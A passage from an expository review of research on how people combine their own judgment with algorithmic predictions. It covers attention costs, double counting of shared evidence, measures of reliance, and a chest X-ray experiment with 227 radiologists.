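Boyacı and colleagues also have a version of their model with three possible answers, in which the algorithm never lowers accuracy. The right answer is yes if both signs are favourable, no if both are unfavourable, and "inconclusive" if they conflict. Suppose that λ is 1 and these answers have chances of 20, 20 and 60 percent. Without the algorithm, the person calls every case inconclusive and is right 60 percent of the time. The algorithm reveals one sign, which rules out either yes or no, and she now finds it worthwhile to investigate which of the two remaining answers is right. Her accuracy rises to 73.1 percent and her effort rises from zero to 0.091. False positives and false negatives each rise from zero to 3.8 percent, but she wrongly calls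 far fewer cases inconclusive.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with the entropy cost, this guarantee extends to any number of possible truths, provided that each has its own right answer and all right answers are worth the same. Their counterexample drops both conditions. A doctor can treat a patient or not, and there are three kinds of patient:

| Kind of patient | Share | Payoff from treating |
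|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 10% | 3 |
| Low risk | 30% | 1 |
| Harmed by the treatment | 60% | −3 |

Not treating always has a payoff of zero, and λ is 1. Without the prediction, the doctor investigates on her own and treats about 23 percent of patients. The average payoff is 0.364, and the disutility of her effort is 0.244.

An algorithm then identifies every severely ill patient without error. The doctor treats those patients, which yields an average payoff of 0.3. Two thirds of the remaining patients would be harmed by treatment and the others would benefit only slightly, so telling them apart isn't worth the effort, and she treats none of them. The average payoff before subtracting effort falls from 0.364 to 0.3, or by 17.6 percent. Before the algorithm, she investigated mainly because she might find someone severely ill, and in doing so she also found some of the low-risk patients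 who would benefit. The algorithm removed that reason to investigate. Her own payoff after subtracting effort rises from 0.12 to 0.3, but the low-risk patients are worse off.

Losses can also occur when each category has its own correct answer but the stakes differ. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a correct classification is worth 30 in three serious categories and 5 in a routine one. When the advice makes "routine" more likely, the person starts to consider that answer and devotes less attention to telling the serious categories apart. For this to happen, there must be at least four categories, and attention must take so much effort that she learns very little in any case. The loss in the example is small, about 0.6 percent.

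A more informative prediction can lead to worse decisions. Chen and colleagues prove that wherever a harmful prediction exists, there is a way to improve the information step by step, from no prediction to the complete truth, that makes decisions first worse and then better. The harm therefore comes from predictions that are informative enough to discourage people from investigating but too incomplete to replace what they would have learned.

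When effort is measured with entropy, a free prediction never lowers the person's payoff after effort is subtracted, even when it makes her decisions worse. Chen and colleagues find that other measures of uncertainty don't guarantee this. In one of their examples, the prediction lowers her payoff both before and after effort is subtracted. This is possible because, under such measures, the same investigation can take more effort when she starts from the belief the prediction gives her than when she starts from her earlier belief.

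### Predictions that take attention to read

The remaining assumption is that reading the prediction takes no effort. This is reasonable for a marker that is either favourable or not, but much less so for a page of probabilities. Several recent models also include the effort of reading the prediction.

One response is to show the user less information. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) discusses algorithms that give a short list of possible answers instead of one. The lists are built to contain the right answer at a set rate over many cases, such as 95 percent. A doctor who assesses photographs of skin conditions can then concentrate on three diagnoses and ignore the rest. But the list doesn't tell her which of the three is most likely, and the 95 percent is an average that may not hold for patients like the one in front of her. For a rationally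 inattentive user, the list takes less effort to check but is also less informative, so whether it helps depends on which effect is larger.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) considers whether an algorithm should report a probability or an output that already accounts for how bad each of the two errors is. Gans argues that the probability is usually better if reading the prediction takes no effort, because the user can set her own threshold for saying yes and change it when her priorities change. Training an algorithm for one particular weighting of the errors tends to make it learn less, and adjusting its output later can't recover the missing information.

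The conclusion can reverse if using a probability takes attention in proportion to the information it contains. An output that already accounts for the harm from each kind of error is simpler, and the user doesn't have to work out the threshold. But it hides differences that matter to a doctor with private information. With a threshold of 25 percent, predictions of 30 and 90 percent both become "treat", so she can no longer tell which patients are worth talking to.

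Chen and colleagues let the person choose how closely to read the prediction before she decides how much to investigate. If there are only two possible truths, their guarantee still holds, because whatever she takes from the prediction is itself a signal, and no signal can make her decisions worse on average. She may also choose not to read the prediction. She can't learn more about the patient from it than she takes in by reading it, so if reading takes more effort per unit of uncertainty removed than investigating does, she is better off investigating the patient directly.

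When there are more than two possible truths, making a prediction easier to read can lead to worse decisions. Chen and colleagues give an example with three possible truths in a row, where an answer is worth less the further it is from the truth. When the prediction is easy to read, the person relies on it and investigates less, and her decisions get worse. If it is somewhat harder to read, she takes less from it but may still not go back to investigating, so she gets little information from either source. She starts investigating again only when she takes so little from the prediction that it no longer discourages her from doing so, and her decisions are then about as good as they were without the algorithm.

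## Counting shared evidence twice

Suppose a doctor must decide whether a patient has pneumonia, and the odds are even to begin with. Her reading of the X-ray is right 80 percent of the time, her physical examination is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When the two conflict, she should go with the examination, so her diagnosis is right for 90 percent of her patients.

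Now she gets an algorithm that reads the same X-ray and always agrees with her reading, and she mistakes it for an independent second opinion. Two independent readings that agree, each right 80 percent of the time, would give odds of 16 to 1, while the examination gives only 9 to 1. So whenever the X-ray and the examination conflict, she now follows the X-ray, and her accuracy falls to 80 percent.

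She loses because of correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. Effort did not contribute to the loss, because she had gathered all her evidence before the prediction arrived. Someone who used the prediction correctly would have known that it added nothing to her own reading and would have lost nothing.

### The gain and the penalty

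Amin and colleagues separate what a prediction offers from what the person does with it. Let $L_H$ be her expected loss when she decides alone, and $\hat L_{HA}$ her expected loss when she has the prediction and uses it in whatever way she actually does. Then

$$L_H-\hat L_{HA}=v(A\mid H)-\mathbb{E}\big[L(d^*,\hat d)\big]$$

The left side is her gain from assistance. The first term on the right is the marginal value of the prediction, which is what it would add if she used it optimally. The second is a penalty for misuse, which measures how far her decision $\hat d$ typically lies from the best decision $d^*$ someone could make with both sources. The prediction makes her decisions worse whenever the penalty exceeds the marginal value. For the doctor with the X-ray, the marginal value is zero and the penalty is ten percentage points.

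Amin and colleagues prove that, for a family of losses that includes squared error, the penalty depends only on the distance between the person's decision and the best one. This is stronger than defining the penalty as whatever is left over, which one could do for any measure of success. With squared error, the best estimate already uses everything in both sources, so its remaining error is unrelated to anything the person knows, and therefore to the gap between her estimate and the best one. So her average squared error is the best estimate's average squared error plus the average squared gap.

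### A model built from clues

To find out when the penalty is the larger term, Amin and colleagues model both sources as drawing on one pool of clues. The person has to estimate a number $Y$, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital, and her loss is the squared error. Each clue equals $Y$ plus a random error, and the errors are independent of each other. The person's own information $H$ is the average of her clues, and the prediction $A$ is the average of the algorithm's clues.

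Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so it grows in proportion to the number of clues. The person's precision is $\tau_H$, the algorithm's is $\tau_A$, and that of the prior estimate $\mu_0$ is $\tau_0$. The overlap, κ, is the share of the algorithm's clues that the person already has. If she has ten clues, the algorithm has nine, and they share six, κ is 6/9, or about 0.67.

A person who neglects the correlation weights each source by its precision, which would be correct if the sources were independent:

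$$\hat d=\frac{\tau_0\mu_0+\tau_H H+\tau_A A}{T},\qquad T=\tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A$$

Her expected loss is the variance of the error in this weighted average. The separate errors of the three sources contribute $(\tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A)/T^2$, which is $1/T$. The shared clues also make the errors of $H$ and $A$ move together, with a covariance of $\kappa/\tau_H$. This adds twice the product of the two weights times the covariance, or $2\kappa\tau_A/T^2$. Altogether,

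$$\hat L_{HA}=\frac{1}{T}+\frac{2\kappa\tau_A}{T^2}$$

The first term is the error she believes she is making. She is unaware of the second, which is zero only if there is no overlap.

The following table sets $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ to 1 and κ to 0.67, and gives the expected squared error for three algorithms.

| Algorithm's precision | Person alone | Algorithm alone | Pair, double counting | Pair, correct use |
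|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.511 | 0.491 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.427 |

The weakest algorithm makes the person perform slightly worse, because its marginal value is 0.009 and the penalty is 0.020. With the strongest algorithm, the marginal value rises to 0.073 and the penalty to 0.036. She gains from this prediction, but she would do even better if she copied it without using her own judgment.

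Suppose each clue has a precision of 0.1, so that the algorithm in the middle row has nine clues and the person lacks only three of them. An algorithm that reported just those three would be much worse on its own, with an error of 0.769. But it would reduce the pair's error to 0.435, because the person would be right to assume that its information is independent of hers. Even a perfect user would have a larger error if she were given the average of all nine clues, because she couldn't fully separate the new clues from the ones she already had. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend training algorithms to predict what people miss.

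### Impairment, synergy and automation

The person alone has an expected loss of $1/(\tau_0+\tau_H)$. Comparing this with the loss of the pair shows that the prediction helps her only if

$$\tau_A>(\tau_0+\tau_H)(2\kappa-1)$$

If the overlap is below one half, the right side is negative and any algorithm helps. If the overlap is above one half, a weak algorithm leads to impairment, meaning the person decides worse with the prediction than without it.

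The algorithm alone has an expected loss of $1/(\tau_0+\tau_A)$. It beats the pair when $2\kappa\tau_A(\tau_0+\tau_A)>\tau_H(\tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A)$, which happens once its precision passes

$$\tau_{\text{auto}}=\frac{\tau_H-2\kappa\tau_0+\sqrt{(\tau_H-2\kappa\tau_0)^2+8\kappa\tau_H(\tau_0+\tau_H)}}{4\kappa}$$

With prior and human precision both at 1, the best arrangement depends on the algorithm's precision as follows:

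| Overlap κ | Person alone is best | Pair is best | Algorithm alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Never | Up to 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

More overlap narrows the range for synergy from both ends, and the range disappears when the overlap, κ, exceeds 0.75. This limit comes from the case where the algorithm is exactly as precise as the person. Each alone has an error of 0.5, while together they have an error of $1/3+2\kappa/9$, which exceeds 0.5 when κ is above 0.75. For other precisions of the prior ($\tau_0$) and the person's information ($\tau_H$), the limit is $\tfrac12+\tau_H/\big(2(\tau_0+\tau_H)\big)$. It is lower when the prior is more precise, because double counting makes the person overconfident and pulls her too far from a good starting estimate.

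In every cell of the table, a person who allowed for the overlap would do at least as well as the machine alone or a person without it. So in this model, both impairment and the case for automation result entirely from misuse.

### Evidence that people double-count

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019), the participants knew exactly how their sources overlapped. The participants, mostly students in Bonn, guessed how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more money for closer guesses. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. Since the second group knew A's estimate, they could work out the other three estimates, so both groups had the same information.

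In one task the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. The right answer given this information is the average of the original four estimates, 7.75. Averaging the four messages instead gives 9.88, because A's high estimate is part of every message. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The true number was 10, so double counting happened to make the second group's median more accurate in this task. The two groups' answers differed significantly in the predicted direction in nine of the ten tasks. At the standard stakes, double counting cost the second group about €2.70 each, nearly half of what participants typically earned from their guesses.

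Enke and Zimmermann report that the median participant in the second group scored 0.68 on a scale where 0 is the right answer and 1 is the plain average of the messages. Most people either corrected for the overlap almost completely or ignored it almost completely, so few scored near the middle.

Enke and Zimmermann also tripled the stakes. Participants then took longer to answer but double-counted just as much, which is evidence against the idea that they saw the problem but found it too much effort to correct. The bias vanished in a version with only two computers and one averaged message, though participants could get the right answer there by repeating that message. The bias came back when the researchers added redundant messages, even though the necessary arithmetic stayed the same. It shrank when participants switched between overlapping and independent sources and were told to watch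 which kind they had. Most people could evidently do the arithmetic, but many didn't notice anything to correct.

Other experiments point to a different mistake, overconfidence in one's own information. In *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence*, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2021) had people state their beliefs one after another, after seeing a private signal and what earlier participants had said. Their behaviour fitted overconfidence in their own signals rather than neglect of redundancy. A researcher interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy likewise attributes most of people's poor use of an AI fact-checking tool to overconfidence. The two mistakes can also occur together. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues neglected the dependence between the AI's predictions and their own information, and, as *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) notes,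 they also gave the predictions too little weight.

The clue model's assumption of complete neglect therefore overstates the average person's error, even if it describes some people well. But doctors may do worse than the students in Bonn, because they are rarely told what evidence an algorithm used.

### How too little trust can help

The same research group later added trust to the model and applied it to yes-or-no decisions. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, express evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds in favour of yes. Independent pieces of evidence then simply add up. A person who neglects the overlap entirely computes

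$$\hat\ell=\ell_H+\beta\,\ell_A$$

where $\ell_H$ is her own evidence, $\ell_A$ is the algorithm's, and β is her trust. She says yes if the sum is positive. At β = 1 she takes the prediction at face value, and at β = 0.5 she gives it half that weight.

With half trust, the doctor with the X-ray would treat the algorithm's odds as 2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Multiplying these by the 4 to 1 from her own reading gives 8 to 1, which is less than the examination's 9 to 1. She would therefore go back to following the examination and be right 90 percent of the time. She would still mistakenly think the two readings are independent, but her distrust would happen to offset the effect of that mistake on her decision.

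In Kong and colleagues' model, a prediction can lower accuracy only if the overlap exceeds $1-\beta/2$. Their formulas give these thresholds, where an algorithm's capability measures how informative its evidence is, as a multiple of the person's:

| Trust β | Overlap above which harm is possible | Capability needed to help, at κ = 0.9 | Capability at which the algorithm alone is best, at κ = 0.5 |
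|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 1.72 |

Lower trust protects her from weak, redundant algorithms. It also wastes the evidence of strong ones, so automation becomes the best choice sooner.

If both answers are equally likely beforehand, only the ratio of her two weights affects her decision, so the right amount of trust can undo correlation neglect completely. That amount is

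$$\beta^*=\frac{\tau_H(1-\kappa)}{\tau_H-\kappa\tau_A}$$

where $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ are now the two capabilities. With half of the algorithm's evidence shared, the best β is 0.67 for an algorithm half as capable as the person, 1 for an equal and 2 for one that is one and a half times as capable. In the last case she should trust the algorithm's evidence more than its face value, because the algorithm already has most of what she knows and her own evidence is what she would otherwise overcount.

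In this version of the model, with even odds and β = 1, double counting reduces accuracy by at most about 1.4 percentage points, whatever the overlap. The loss was much larger in the pneumonia example because the doubled X-ray outweighed the examination whenever the two conflicted. In Kong and colleagues' model, the strength of the evidence varies smoothly from case to case, so double counting changes the answer only in close cases. With even odds, there is also no prior estimate for an overconfident person to stray from, and synergy remains possible at any overlap below 1. When one answer is likelier beforehand, synergy is again possible only up to a lower level of overlap.

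### Estimates from ChatBench

Kong and colleagues estimated trust and overlap from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), a data set in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered alone and stated how confident she was, then saw an AI's response and gave a final answer. The AI, assigned at random, was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both from 2024. Kong and colleagues used 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers in which the AI recommended a definite option.

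Assistance raised accuracy from 61.2 to 82.4 percent. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1 percent, but GPT-4o alone reached 88.4 percent, so automation would have been better, judged by accuracy alone. Workers with Llama reached 79.5 percent and Llama alone reached 78.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Assistance therefore produced substantial augmentation but no clear synergy with either AI.

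Kong and colleagues estimate β at 0.285, so workers gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. A second method gives 0.254. Both figures depend on how one measures the AI's evidence. The researchers used its success rate on each question over up to 50 runs. For 62 percent of the observations, the AI was either always right or always wrong, and they capped the odds in those cases at 199 to 1. The workers, however, saw only one response, so they could not know the AI's success rate over repeated runs.

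Multiplying the log-odds by 0.285 turns 199 to 1 into about 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 82 percent. The two AIs were right 84 percent of the time on average. A sensible worker who knew only this average would therefore have weighted the AI much as the real workers did. The weight of "a quarter" is probably due more to what the workers couldn't see than to distrust.

Workers did distrust GPT-4o somewhat, though. When their first answer differed from GPT-4o's, they switched to GPT-4o's about 70 percent of the time, and always switching would have raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule that chose between the two answers using the worker's confidence and the AI's success rate on the question. The rule followed GPT-4o in about 92 percent of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than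 the workers. Unlike the rule, the workers could read Llama's reasoning and use it to reject some bad answers.

We can learn little about double counting from these data. The direct estimates of overlap are 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. With β at 0.285, ignoring the overlap could hurt someone only if it exceeded 0.86. An indirect method gives 0.48 and 0.37, but in the clue model this would mean that workers shared more evidence with each AI than the workers themselves had. Kong and colleagues reject the hypothesis that workers ignored the overlap altogether, but one of their methods estimates that workers took about a third of it into account, while the other estimates 100 percent.

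Estimated overlap was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and zero in moral reasoning. Two people who solve an equation by the textbook method are likely to make the same mistake, and the same may be true of a person and an AI. Overlap could be much higher in a field where experts and algorithms learn from the same images or records, and the model predicts harm when overlap is high.

### Does automation win in the end?

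Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes unavoidable if algorithms keep improving and people don't get better at using them. In their model, the algorithm's precision rises, while the overlap and the person's mistake stay the same, until the precision passes the threshold for automation. Each part of this argument needs to be checked separately.

The person's mistake could shrink. If she learned to allow for the overlap completely, the algorithm alone would never beat the pair. Enke and Zimmermann found that directing people's attention to the overlap helped considerably, but they saw little if any learning in a related market experiment, despite extensive feedback. In the ChatBench data, workers responded to GPT-4o and Llama in much the same way, although one was clearly better. This suggests that people won't automatically adjust when a better model arrives, but each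 worker used only one of the AIs, and briefly, so it is weak evidence about someone who works with an algorithm for years.

The argument for assuming constant overlap is that if an algorithm improves by drawing more clues at random from a fixed pool, it picks up clues the person has and clues she lacks in steady proportions. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap can change if the pool expands or if people direct their attention elsewhere. For example, a doctor reduces the overlap if she stops checking the laboratory results that an algorithm already covers and spends the time talking to patients. With prior and human precision still at 1, reducing the overlap from 0.67 to 0.45 raises the threshold for automation from 1.10 to 1.55.

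The least obvious assumption is that the algorithm can access enough evidence to reach the threshold. The algorithm alone beats the pair only if $2\kappa\tau_A(\tau_0+\tau_A)$ exceeds $\tau_H(\tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A)$, where $\kappa\tau_A$ is the precision of the clues they share. If the algorithm can access at most half of the person's evidence, $\kappa\tau_A$ is at most $\tau_H/2$. The first expression is then at most $\tau_H(\tau_0+\tau_A)$, which is always less than the second. So the algorithm alone never beats the pair, however many other clues it collects and however completely the person neglects the overlap. At an overlap of 0.45, the algorithm must have about 70 percent of the person's evidence before it should decide alone.

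The claim that automation is inevitable is therefore plausible only for algorithms that can eventually learn nearly everything the person knows. Once the algorithm knows everything she does, she has nothing to add, and if she double-counts shared evidence, she starts making decisions worse before that point. The claim does not extend to a doctor whose evidence comes mostly from unrecorded conversations, because the algorithm cannot learn from them.

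In the model of yes-or-no decisions, a person who trusts the algorithm too little, with β below one half, can do worse with its help than it does alone, even if their information doesn't overlap. At the ChatBench estimate of β, 0.285, an algorithm 2.3 times as capable as she is outperforms the pair because she gives its evidence too little weight. By that standard, both AIs should have clearly outperformed the pairs that used them. Llama didn't, which again suggests that workers made some use of its reasoning.

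The effect of improving an algorithm also depends on which evidence it gains. When an algorithm with a precision of 1 and an overlap of 0.45 is paired with a person who neglects the overlap, the pair's expected squared error is 0.433, compared with 0.5 for either alone. If the algorithm's precision rises to 1.3 and all the additional evidence is new to the person, say from a sensor she has no access to, the pair's error falls to 0.386. If all the additional evidence comes from transcripts of her own conversations with patients, the pair's error rises to 0.441. The algorithm's own error is 0.435 in both cases, so the same improvement on a benchmark leaves the pair more accurate than the algorithm alone in the first case but less accurate in the second, which favors automation.

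## How people weigh a prediction against their own information

If the doctor and the algorithm in the running example each decided alone, they would disagree about 488 of every 1,000 patients. A doctor who sees the algorithm's prediction has to settle each of these disagreements. We can judge how well she does this only by comparing her results with what she could have achieved.

### A standard for reliance

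Researchers have usually called reliance on an algorithm appropriate when a person follows its correct recommendations and rejects its wrong ones. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition leads to contradictions. When a person using an algorithm does worse than the algorithm alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. But in several experiments where this happened, most of the losses came from people accepting wrong recommendations, which the definition counts as relying on the algorithm too much.

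The definition also counts bad luck as error. The ideal doctor in the running example rejects the algorithm's yes for the 264 patients who have a favourable marker but make a bad impression. The drug would have worked for 72 of them, so those 72 cases count as relying too little, although nobody with her information could have done better.

Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision maker who knows how reliable both sources are and chooses between their two answers. They measure reliance as the share of disagreements in which the final answer is the algorithm's. The ideal doctor follows the algorithm only when its answer is no, which happens in 224 of the 488 disagreements, so her reliance is 46 percent.

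A real doctor can fall short of this by following the algorithm too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. If $R$ is the ideal result, $B$ the actual result and $R_\gamma$ the best possible result for someone who follows the algorithm exactly as often as the real doctor does, then

$$R-B=(R-R_\gamma)+(R_\gamma-B)$$

The first difference is the reliance loss and the second is the discrimination loss. The table shows both losses for five doctors, in correct decisions per 1,000 patients.

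| How the doctor settles the 488 disagreements | Right | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the algorithm in the right 224 | 880 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows it | 760 | 120 | 0 |
| Never follows it | 656 | 224 | 0 |
| Follows it in 224, chosen at random | 704 | 0 | 176 |
| Follows it in 400, chosen at random | 741 | 80 | 59 |

The doctor in the fourth row follows the algorithm exactly as often as the ideal doctor does, but she gets fewer patients right than the algorithm would alone. Persuading her to trust it more could raise her total to 760 patients at best. She can do better than that only by learning which of its recommendations to doubt.

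Guo and colleagues applied this method to three earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school admission test with the help of an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. Explanations of the AI's answers did not help, and Bansal and colleagues suspected this was because the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than the ideal decision maker would have, but this accounted for very little of the loss, most of which came from people misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

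The size of this discrimination loss depends on how well the ideal decision maker is assumed to perform. Because almost every case in these experiments was unique, the main analysis in effect assumes that the ideal decision maker always knows which of the two answers is right, which no real person could. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a less demanding benchmark that groups similar cases, and report that their conclusions held.

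In another of the experiments, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision maker would have gained almost nothing from adding the human answers to the AI's, so the experiment was very unlikely to find synergy. People were better at choosing when to follow the AI if they knew its accuracy than if they saw a heatmap of the words behind its answer.

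The method covers choices between two finished answers. When a person and an algorithm both state probabilities, the person can also adjust her own estimate part of the way towards the algorithm's, which raises the question of how far she should go.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In a study first released in 2023 and revised in August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The radiologists used a slider to state how likely each condition was, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They saw X-rays alone, with the patient's clinical history, with the AI's predictions, or with both. Comparing these four setups shows what the history and the predictions each contributed.

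The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 academic model trained on 224,316 X-rays. It estimated the probability of each condition from the image alone. Because the model is old, its accuracy in the experiment doesn't indicate what current systems can do.

Before they started, the radiologists read how CheXpert had performed against other radiologists and looked at its output for 50 example patients. They also learned that CheXpert used only the X-ray, and they had to correctly answer questions about the instructions. In a survey at the end, only 16 percent thought the AI was inaccurate.

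Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients each, 15 in each condition. Nobody in this group saw the same patient twice, so their answers can't show how one radiologist's opinion of one patient changes when she sees the prediction. Another 33 therefore read each of their 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would forget the earlier prediction. The last 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

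The main results concern two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart. CheXpert scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfectly distinguishing patients who have a condition from those who don't. It did better than 78 percent of the radiologists. Optimally combining its predictions with the radiologists' own would have scored 0.88, so the radiologists had something to add, though the possible gain over the AI alone was modest.

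They took notice of the predictions. When they saw them, the gap between their own probabilities and CheXpert's shrank by 18.3 percent. On average, however, they became no more accurate. The clinical history did help, reducing their average error by 4.0 percent. It helped about as much with the AI's prediction as without it, so there is no sign that the prediction made this contextual information either more or less valuable to the radiologists. (An ideal user of both might have shown such an effect.)

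The predictions didn't save time either. Radiologists took 2.8 minutes per patient on average, and about 4 percent longer with the AI's predictions. Lack of motivation probably doesn't explain these results, because they were much the same for radiologists who could win a $120 bonus for accuracy. The participants also did about as well as the hospital radiologists who originally diagnosed the same patients.

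### Why the predictions did not help on average

The average effect was close to zero because the predictions improved accuracy in some cases and reduced it in others. Radiologists who saw CheXpert's prediction became more accurate when it gave a condition a very low probability, but less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made those who were already confident that a condition was absent less accurate.

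The pattern of harm remained when Agarwal and colleagues looked only at patients on whom the specialists' opinion was clear. The study had defined the truth by turning the average opinion of five specialists into a yes or a no. Middling predictions may often belong to patients about whom the specialists were unsure, so the harm could otherwise have been an artefact of that definition.

To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight they gave to each source. Let $p_H$ be a radiologist's probability without the AI, $\hat p$ her probability with it, and $\ell_A$ the evidence in the prediction, measured in log-odds. The model is

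$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=b\,\ell_A+d\,\ln\frac{p_H}{1-p_H}$$

An ideal radiologist has $b=d=1$, provided $\ell_A$ counts only what the prediction adds to her own reading. The estimates for the radiologists in the study are 0.26 for $b$ and 0.88 for $d$, so they gave their own opinion nearly full weight but treated 9-to-1 evidence from the AI as if it were less than 2 to 1.

The workers in the ChatBench data gave the AI a similarly low weight, probably because they saw a single answer and couldn't know how reliable it was. The radiologists saw CheXpert's probability itself, but they may still have misjudged how informative it was. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of the AI.

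Underweighting can't explain why some predictions did harm. A radiologist who gives a prediction too little weight still adjusts her assessment in the right direction, but not far enough. If the prediction changes her decision, an ideal radiologist would have changed it too.

The harm suggests a second mistake, which is that people neglect the overlap between the prediction and their own information. In the clue model, this neglect makes people too confident. It can also lead a person to adjust their judgment in the wrong direction, as an invented example with 1,000 patients shows.

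| Patients | Number | With the disease | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Radiologist sees a shadow | 250 | 150 | 60% |
| AI says 30 percent | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Shadow, and AI says 30 percent | 100 | 50 | 50% |

A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and thinks the patient has a 60 percent chance of having the disease. An AI that uses the same X-ray then predicts 30 percent. The AI usually predicts more than that for patients with a visible shadow, so she should lower her estimate to 50 percent. Instead, she takes the prediction as a sign of disease because it is higher than the 20 percent for an average patient. If she treats the prediction as independent of what she saw and gives it full weight, she raises her estimate to 72 percent. With the weights from the experiment, she raises it to 62 percent.

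The real radiologists similarly raised their estimates on average when CheXpert gave a probability between 20 and 60 percent, whereas an ideal radiologist would have lowered them. Of the models that Agarwal and colleagues compared, only the one that includes neglect of overlap reproduces this.

They also sorted the radiologists' assessments by how neglecting overlap should affect them. In 25 percent of cases, a radiologist who neglects overlap should still move in the right direction without going too far, and the prediction reduced the average error by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 22 percent, she should move in the wrong direction, and the prediction increased the error by 0.042. In the remaining cases, she should move in the right direction but might overshoot, and the prediction increased the error by 0.032. Weighted by how common the cases are, these effects almost cancel out.

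Radiologists lowered their estimates when CheXpert was confident that a condition was absent. The results therefore don't fit the simpler explanation either, that radiologists let the AI raise their estimates but never lower them because they are afraid of being sued for missing something.

Radiologists also differed in whether the AI helped them, with 48 percent improving on average. Agarwal and colleagues cite two studies of which radiologists benefit. Yu and colleagues (2024) found that neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicts who will benefit, while Martin (2026) found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically.

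### Who should read which X-ray

An ideal radiologist should see the AI's prediction for every patient. For real radiologists, Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether each case should go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist with the AI's prediction. The choice depends on what the AI predicts, the roughly $10 that a radiologist's reading costs, and how harmful a missed diagnosis is. They inferred from the radiologists' recommendations that a false positive is about half as bad as a false negative.

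For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should read more of the cases, up to 51 percent, and they should read most of these without seeing the prediction. The AI should decide the other 49 percent even when the radiologist's time hardly matters, because it is more accurate on those cases. In most of them, it predicts with high confidence that the condition is absent. Seeing the prediction makes radiologists more accurate on such cases, but still less accurate than the AI alone.

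If the radiologists were ideal, the AI would decide 21 percent of cases alone even if a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, because the radiologists would agree with it anyway. They would read the rest, almost always with the AI's prediction. The recommendation to keep radiologists and predictions apart is therefore a response to the mistakes the radiologists in the experiment made, and it would no longer apply if training corrected those mistakes. The experiment didn't test such training.

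A better AI would also change how cases should be divided between it and the radiologists. It should presumably handle more of them, and if it also used the clinical history, the radiologists would have less to add. The estimated weights describe people, so they may still apply when CheXpert is replaced, but they come from an AI that gave only a number. Agarwal and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for generative AI, which can also give its reasons.

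A later experiment on fact-checking partly supports the radiology results. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) again found that people responded too weakly to confident AI predictions. They were able to separate two possible reasons, and concluded that people's overconfidence in their own judgement mattered more than a low opinion of the AI. The best policy was again to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. Unlike in the radiology study, this policy also showed people the AI's prediction in the uncertain cases, though the benefit of doing so was negligible.

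### The same weight for every case

The radiologists' private information was hard to separate from the information already in the AI's prediction, because both came from the same image. Separating them should be easier when a person knows one specific fact that the algorithm lacks. She can depart from the algorithm's prediction when she has such a fact and follow it otherwise.

People tend to make their own prediction, look at the algorithm's and settle on a weighted average of the two. They use much the same weight every time, whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025) calls this habit naïve advice-weighting.

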